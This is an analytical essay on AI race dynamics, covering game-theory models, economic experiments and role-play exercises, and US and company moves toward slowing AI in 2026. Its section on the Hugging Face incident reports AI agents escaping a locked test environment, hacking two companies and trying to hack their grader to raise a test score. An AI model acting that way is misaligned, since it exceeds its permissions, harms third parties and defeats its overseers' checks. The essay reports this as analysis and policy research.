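An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, restates the argument as a claim that states race because they consider certain defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe. In the formal model, players can race without this preference. In the example above, they race even though losing to a working AI is worth 0 to them and a catastrophe is worth -100.

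### The assumptions behind the result

The RAND table already contains Tan's result, although the result looks like a refutation of the RAND model. In both, *c* disappears once the rival races. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while his players are already in one and each assumes the other will accelerate.

The first assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would hold back, a player would get 0 by waiting and −6 by deploying an AI worth 30, so the player would wait. A larger catastrophe would make waiting even more attractive. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this assumption matters. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike stays safe, and the threshold for striking rises with the damage a war would do. With winner-takes-all payoffs, his formula for that threshold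 is the same as the one for when deploying AGI is worthwhile, and the only difference is what happens to the side that waits.

This assumption is most plausible in the last weeks of a close race, if neither side can see what the other is doing or if one side's leaders dismiss the danger. It is much less plausible years earlier, when a rival has nothing to deploy. Tan accepts that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind has time to be careful. The assumption is also a poor fit when each side adjusts its pace to the other's, as firms do in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

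The second assumption is that holding back does not lower the risk. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment with an equally dangerous AI. Suppose instead that the rival would take longer and deploy an AI with a 90 percent chance of working. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the player expects to lose 10 by following and 6 by deploying first, so the player still deploys first. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the player expects to lose 100 by following and 186 by deploying first, so the player holds back. The player's preference switches when the loss from catastrophe reaches 140. If holding back lowers the risk even a little, a large enough shared loss therefore deters the player from deploying first.

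The effect can also reverse. If a player believes its rival is more careless, with only a 70 percent chance of success, the advantage of going first rises from 14 to 24 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and to 114 when it means a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. He notes that Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman have all justified building powerful AI by the need to keep it out of less careful or less democratic hands. Each may sincerely believe he is the most careful developer, though they can't all be right.

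Whether restraint lowers the risk depends partly on what happens after the first AGI appears. One side's caution may achieve little if the first AGI settles the contest at once and both sides use the same safety methods. But the second AGI might also be able to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 essay's model shows the difference when victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9, and any given AI has a 20 percent chance of escaping control. If only the first AI matters, a side facing a racing rival gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by refraining. If both AIs get built and either can destroy everyone, racing gives about −3.2 and refraining still gives −2.6, so it is better to stop even if the other side won't.

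In Roussel and colleagues' model, caution by one side can also help. In the example where the leader pauses and the laggard races, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

Two later models by Gan give different results for unilateral restraint. In the model of competing companies, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow part of the way as well, so its restraint has some effect. In the model of two countries, a leader that caps its own risk while the follower races can raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, with the follower's contribution growing from 13 to 47 percentage points. Tan's assumption that restraint has no effect lies between these cases, and the evidence doesn't show which of the three is closest to the truth.

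### Liability, prize-sharing and inspection

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes changing the payoffs in two ways.

The first is liability that falls only on whoever deploys. A developer would post collateral and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Because the follower pays nothing, this cost doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a liability of twice *D* would make a player wait until deployment benefits the two sides taken together. In the example with a catastrophe of 100, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan admits that nobody can post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, so he sees the rule as a guide for smaller disasters. Even then, a state that expects to dominate the world might be willing to lose the collateral.

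His second remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share has to be at least

(1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

This is 40 percent in the example and 49 percent if the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, but it never reaches half. The RAND numbers show the same effect. With a shared loss of 10, both countries race when the payoffs are 100 and 20. If they divided the same total as 76 and 44, the gain from racing would fall to 9.6 and restraint would become stable.

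A promise to share the winnings is hard to enforce between states because the loser collects only after the winner has won. A court can enforce a company's windfall clause, a promise to distribute extraordinary profits, but a state with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory avoids this problem by sharing the technology before anyone has won, though it creates other problems.

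Tan expects inspection to calm a race early on but to be dangerous near the end, because a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unfinished system in desperation. He therefore wants inspection combined with prize-sharing, so that the state that is behind has a reason to wait.

He also expects little from a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster that many people hope would make governments more cautious, because it would raise estimates of *D*, which his players ignore. But in the RAND model, an accident that raised both countries' estimate of the shared loss from 10 to 40 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The two predictions are compatible if the accidents happen at different times. An early accident could help countries that are still deciding whether to race, while the same accident a week before deployment might change nothing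 unless it quickly led to enforceable rules.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), Eduard Kapelko objects that no world government exists to impose Tan's remedies. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them a fee and spend it on safety research. Laboratories would join because the deals were profitable, but the deals would also speed up development, so the fee has to offset the extra danger. In Kapelko's model, the research eventually closes the suicide region, but only if it makes AI safer without also making it much more capable.

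## 2008 to 2026: experiments on danger, rivalry and cooperation

Models of AI races assume that each player works out the best move from the payoffs. Real people may not, so researchers have had volunteers play simplified versions of these games with money at stake. In two well-known experiments on climate change, the players share a loss but gain nothing by beating each other. In a 2026 experiment on an AI race, the players compete for a prize, but each risks only their own money rather than a shared loss. Other researchers have run role-play exercises in which people act as governments and AI companies.

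### A shared loss without a rival

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated part of it, describes the rules. Each member of a group of six started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

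Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent. People therefore cooperated more when the shared danger was greater.

This is roughly how self-interested players would behave. A member who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each member keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €4 when it is 90 percent. At 10 percent, even a fully cooperative group would do better on average by paying nothing. More worryingly, half the groups failed at 90 percent, even though failure cost them so much.

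Milinski's players could see each other's payments but could not talk, and talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better in a similar game when players could share how they felt and what they expected, although the real free riders ignored these messages.

### When nobody knows where the disaster begins

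In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of how many chips they would buy. They then all bought their chips at the same time.

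Each student finished with €32.50 if all ten bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 each finished with €22.75, because the group missed the target. As in a coordination game, a student earned more by contributing as long as the others did.

In some groups, a computerised spinning wheel afterwards picked a loss between €10 and €20, a target between 100 and 200 chips, or both. Each version of the game had ten groups.

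| What the students knew beforehand | Groups that avoided disaster | Average pledged | Average bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss and the target | 8 of 10 | 147 chips | 151 chips |
| Only the target | 10 of 10 | 144 chips | 156 chips |
| Only the loss | 0 of 10 | 158 chips | 77 chips |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 155 chips | 80 chips |

Cooperation did not change significantly when students didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but it collapsed when they didn't know the point at which the disaster would begin. When students knew the target, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged when they didn't know it.

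This happened because uncertainty about the target turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. With an uncertain target, one more €1 chip cut the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. The buyer also got the usual 5 cents, and so lost 80 cents on a chip that was worth €2 to the group. If the other nine students each bought all 20 of their chips, a student who skipped the €1 chips could expect €38, compared with €30 for buying everything.

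Partial uncertainty about the threshold can be enough to make cooperation fail. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed while the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail once the range passed a certain width, and a second experiment strongly supported this. Still, people seem to contribute more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists somewhere than when there isn't one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

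AI looks more like the games with an unknown target. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be, or how carelessly built, before people lose control of it. If the experiments are a guide, governments could agree that the danger is catastrophic, promise to be careful and still each do too little. Negotiators could set a limit, such as a cap on computing power, but going slightly over it would not automatically cause a disaster, so fear of disaster alone would not make developers comply. For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties that make joining an agreement worthwhile. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

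These experiments are less informative about a race for power, because a student who held back saved a few euros but gained no power over the others. The expected loss was €15 in every version of the 2012 experiment, so it tested how people's knowledge of the danger affected cooperation, not whether a greater danger increased it.

### A race with private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a rival and a prize. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and analysed the results from 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

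The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. The rules were:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.
2. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending.
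4. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.
5. The winner, or each player in a tie, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The last two columns of the table show average earnings per player, calculated from the rules for a race of average length (nine rounds).

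| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 points | 61 points |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 points | 27 points |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 points | 7 points |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They also asked each volunteer to choose between gambles of increasing riskiness, and these choices did not predict who would play Unsafe.

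The rules may partly explain why the higher risk had so little effect. If a rival chooses Safe in all nine rounds, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with a small chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent. A player who also chooses Safe in every round ties and gets 59 points.

Players did choose Unsafe more often at 10 percent risk, but that comparison is weaker evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. About 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

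When they looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In one of their simpler models, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This fits the idea that rivals hold back only while others do. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn that it does not isolate cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

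The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

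The experiment does not test whether a shared loss produces restraint, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. The loser of the race kept all their points however reckless the winner had been, so a rival's carelessness mattered only because it could help the rival win. The 90 percent treatment made winning recklessly less attractive without giving the players a common danger to avoid.

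The experiment also doesn't test the escalation view directly, because the prize was always 100 points and every player had a rival. A better test of both views would let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, and would vary the size of that loss and the size of the prize separately. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend further experiments on monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

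### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. The figures below show the share of Unsafe choices for five of the models, with ten races at each level of risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
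|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the private risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human average, but its sequences of moves were unlike most people's. Its choices also depended little on its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

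Small changes in the prompt affected the models' choices more than the rules did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious, the models they tested this on chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. A simulated AI race between language models could therefore look reckless or careful depending on the model and the prompt, and is a poor guide to what people would do.

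### Intelligence Rising

Role-play exercises give up experimental control for realism. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, many of whom worked on AI or were training to.

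The company teams usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Companies tended to side with their own country, and spying was widespread. A bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other bloc from deploying its most powerful AI. Several teams often built AI that powerful at about the same time, so there was not always a single winner.

Teams made agreements to slow down and focus on safety, but they struggled to trust each other and often cheated. Companies usually cooperated with each other only when a government took them over or brought them into a partnership. Even so, good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

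The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often depended on a promise that each state, democratic or not, would keep its autonomy after someone built transformative AI. Such a promise makes losing the race less harmful to a state without making AI any less dangerous. If they are right, a rival may accept second place once it no longer expects the winner to dominate it. Players would still have to believe the promise, and the facilitators admit that such agreements are hard to design.

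The three facilitators also helped to design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper, so their expectations may have shaped both the stories and the conclusions. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worried about AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where that concern is common.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one later game in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. With human-level AI close, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was then only a matter of time, but the teams kept racing. In the game's version of 2027, one team released a model without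 being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control and killed everyone.

The Paris players ignored a clear warning of a shared loss, which fits the escalation view. But they lost nothing real when humanity died in the game, and its rules assume that very powerful AI is near and probably dangerous. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how fast things could go wrong, and a game meant to teach that is bound to produce disasters fairly often.

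Government officials have run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that from 2022 his staff simulated American and Chinese moves and countermoves in the White House Situation Room to see how an AI race might unfold. He would not say how the exercises ended.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND runs a series of exercises in which players advise the American president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

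The players disagreed about what to do, largely depending on which risk worried them most. Those who cared more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

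This is the most direct evidence from these exercises on how beliefs about the stakes affect policy. Players who faced the same crisis gave different advice depending on whether they stressed the harm from losing or the harm both sides would suffer, as the theory predicts. However, the exercise did not assign these beliefs at random, so existing distrust of China might have made some players both fear losing more and prefer to race. The players also advised only the American side, so the exercise could not show whether China would have accepted an understanding.

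Many players also wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were credible. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. These steps would help the United States move faster before it knew whether it was in a close race.

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* counts hundreds of exercises beyond these six. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. More runs make it easier to see how people like these react to a particular scenario, but they don't show how likely the scenario is. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

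The scenario also influences the advice. Two Moonshots begins with China having already decided to race, which makes restraint look riskier. If the first report had described a Chinese offer to open data centres to inspectors, the same players might have given quite different advice.

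## July to December 2026: calls to slow down, a voluntary accord and US–China talks

In July 2026 the AI companies faced a small real crisis, unlike the invented ones in RAND's games. Over the next five months, several of the people racing to build AI asked for help in slowing down. The heads of four rival companies backed a slower pace, six companies promised President Trump that auditors could check their safety work, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. These events are the best evidence so far for the restraint view, but most of them required the participants to give up very little, and AI kept improving quickly.

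### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told them to do this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

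Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident shook Sam Altman. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Pausing training is a sacrifice for an AI company, but factories also stop work after accidents. OpenAI was dealing with its own fault, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would behave if nothing had gone wrong.

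A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request was for Washington to back international work on technical tools and rules that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Senior executives signed too, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024.

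The 2026 letter asked for much less than the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not say that it already was. People who run research at the leading developers signed it, whereas the 2023 letter had failed to persuade those companies. OpenAI welcomed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so.

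A letter and a company statement are both at the first of the four steps of cooperation, and neither committed anyone to a slower pace. The verification tools would matter more than the letter, because rivals need a way to check on each other before they can agree on a verified limit.

Axios described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The letter is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because in both the companies would gain if a government could bind them all at once.

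### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers had to slow down. In February his company had weakened its safety policy because it expected rivals to race ahead. It had also said that one laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider debate that it thought was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

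Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was the Hugging Face incident. He described the agents as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

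Both reasons concern a shared loss, since a botnet on that scale would hurt every company and country. But recursive self-improvement also increases the reward for winning, because a company whose AI improves itself might gain a permanent lead over its competitors. Aschenbrenner used this kind of forecast in 2024 to argue for racing. Amodei saw the same forecast starting to come true and asked for a slower pace. His words, at least, match what the restraint view predicts.

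Amodei partly accepted the argument that safety researchers need powerful models to study. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Models had since become good enough to learn from, and he believed an extra year or two before they reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

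His plan had three parts, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
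3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic promised to do only the first of these unilaterally. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, and within two days *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported support from other company leaders. In 2023 Altman and Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that proposed no specific policy. This time they endorsed a slowdown but did not say how much their own companies would slow down.

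Anthropic kept its promise fairly quickly, announcing on 15 October that six staff of METR, the testing organisation, would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Admitting evaluators is an exchange of information, the second step, and a company gives up some secrecy by doing it. It may also avoid part of the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, where an inspector who learns enough to detect cheating also learns how to attack the state being inspected. METR doesn't build competing models, so it has less use for what it sees than a rival laboratory would. The redactions suggest that the companies still worry about leaks. So far the evaluators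 also have no agreed limit on the pace of AI development to enforce. They can confirm that Anthropic does what it has promised, but this is useful to OpenAI only if OpenAI cares about the promise.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments were meanwhile preparing for their first talks on AI since Trump's return. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says they planned to meet before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They met the weekend before the visit, alongside trade consultations that Xinhua called "candid, in-depth and constructive" in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed at those meetings for a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz.

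Trump and Xi held talks at the White House on 24 September and met again the next day. Their governments described the results differently.

According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that both countries had strong AI capabilities and might compete but "may cooperate even more". He said they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about American limits on chip sales. He also said that AI had to stay under human control and that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. The ministry's paragraph on AI does not mention an incident channel.

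The White House was more specific. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, as Berkowitz quotes it, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits (next meeting by November) and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI in general, though the Chinese ministry's English text still calls it AI.

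The channel is on the second step, like the 1963 hotline that some people compared it to. It sets no limits, but it might prevent a war if, for example, an escaped American model attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. How much the channel is used will depend on what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz found no clear answer to that. A government that reports an accident also reveals what its companies can build and how badly they control it, so it may prefer not to report one if it thinks the race is close.

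The summit did not make Trump keener on rules either. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that he was reluctant at the time to add guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. He gave the danger less weight than the benefits of leading, or the harm of letting China catch up.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that their interests "will not always coincide". The dialogue came with no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

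If the United States and China do swap testing methods, each will give the other valuable information, because a good test for dangerous abilities reveals which ones a country's experts have learned to look for. Such a swap would go further than the 2024 Geneva talks, where the two sides mostly described their policies and exchanged complaints.

Bessent said that the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. A day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened there on 18 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump went to Shenzhen, and the White House later celebrated the trip in *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). It remains unclear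 whether the AI dialogue held its November meeting or settled anything.

### The White House Accord

Four days after Xi left the White House, Trump gathered leaders of the American AI industry there. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), they included Amodei, Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Their six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

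The companies agreed to four layers of oversight for their most capable models: internal controls, internal audits, independent audits and board supervision. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards also cover preventing AI from entering systems it was not meant to enter, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

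Nobody can enforce the Accord. Its signatories called it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and as Gan notes, it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

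On its first day in office, the Trump administration revoked the order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Twenty months later, it was asking the same companies to let outsiders audit them under a voluntary framework, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to make the framework binding. The administration still feared China, but if that fear alone determined American policy, the White House would have had no reason to revive any safety checks.

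On 3 December the White House set two deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check.

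The Accord is on the third step, a voluntary rule. Hiring an auditor costs very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the signatures alone are weak evidence of restraint. A better test will come if an auditor finds a company's controls inadequate just before an important launch. Some competitors also did not sign, including Amazon, which released its own model on 1 December, and all Chinese developers.

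### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. A developer whose new model was much stronger than the last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government would also be able to block risky training.

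Amodei still rejected a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted companies in democracies to show restraint while keeping a lead over China, and he wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety without lifting its controls on chip exports. The shared loss seems to have changed his mind about American rivals more than about Chinese rivals.

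Anthropic also took some measures by itself:

- It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text.) Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) cites better security as a reason, and Amodei also mentioned alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
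- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's pause in July. A leading developer slowed down because of what it feared might happen, even though its competitors were releasing models. Meta had launched Muse Wonder in October, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This is hard to explain on the escalation view, because a company that expected its rivals to take advantage and cared mainly about being first would have started training on time.

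The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. If the new model made research 30 percent faster, they would lose about four days' worth of work at the old pace by waiting two weeks, and 18 to 27 days' worth by waiting 60 to 90 days. If it made research five times as fast, they would lose 56 days' worth in two weeks. The wait therefore slows ordinary progress very little but would slow a runaway process much more, which is presumably why Amodei chose it.

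The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 in the proposed law follows the pattern of its February policy, in which Anthropic did less alone than it recommended for everyone. The same doubt applies, since a company might also do this to get credit for caution while giving up little.

None of Anthropic's measures fits neatly into the four steps, because no rival agreed to anything. The delay is unilateral restraint that puts the company at a disadvantage. METR's staff could in principle confirm that Anthropic has kept to the delay. A verified limit between companies would need much the same arrangement, but with at least one other company bound by the limit.

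Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November at $83 a share. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the price had dipped below that level the week before the essay, and rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's trading in a volatile stock proves little, but a company that expects investors to punish any delay may be wrong, and that mistake could make it race harder than it needs to.

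### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the delay's length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, so the January run can use whatever its researchers discover. Other companies also keep training, and one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first.

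Progress has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used OpenAI's published figures to calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At the new rate, six weeks bring as much improvement as 42 weeks did before. A company that delays for six weeks may therefore give up a good deal of progress. But its safety researchers also have only the same six weeks to prepare for a larger improvement.

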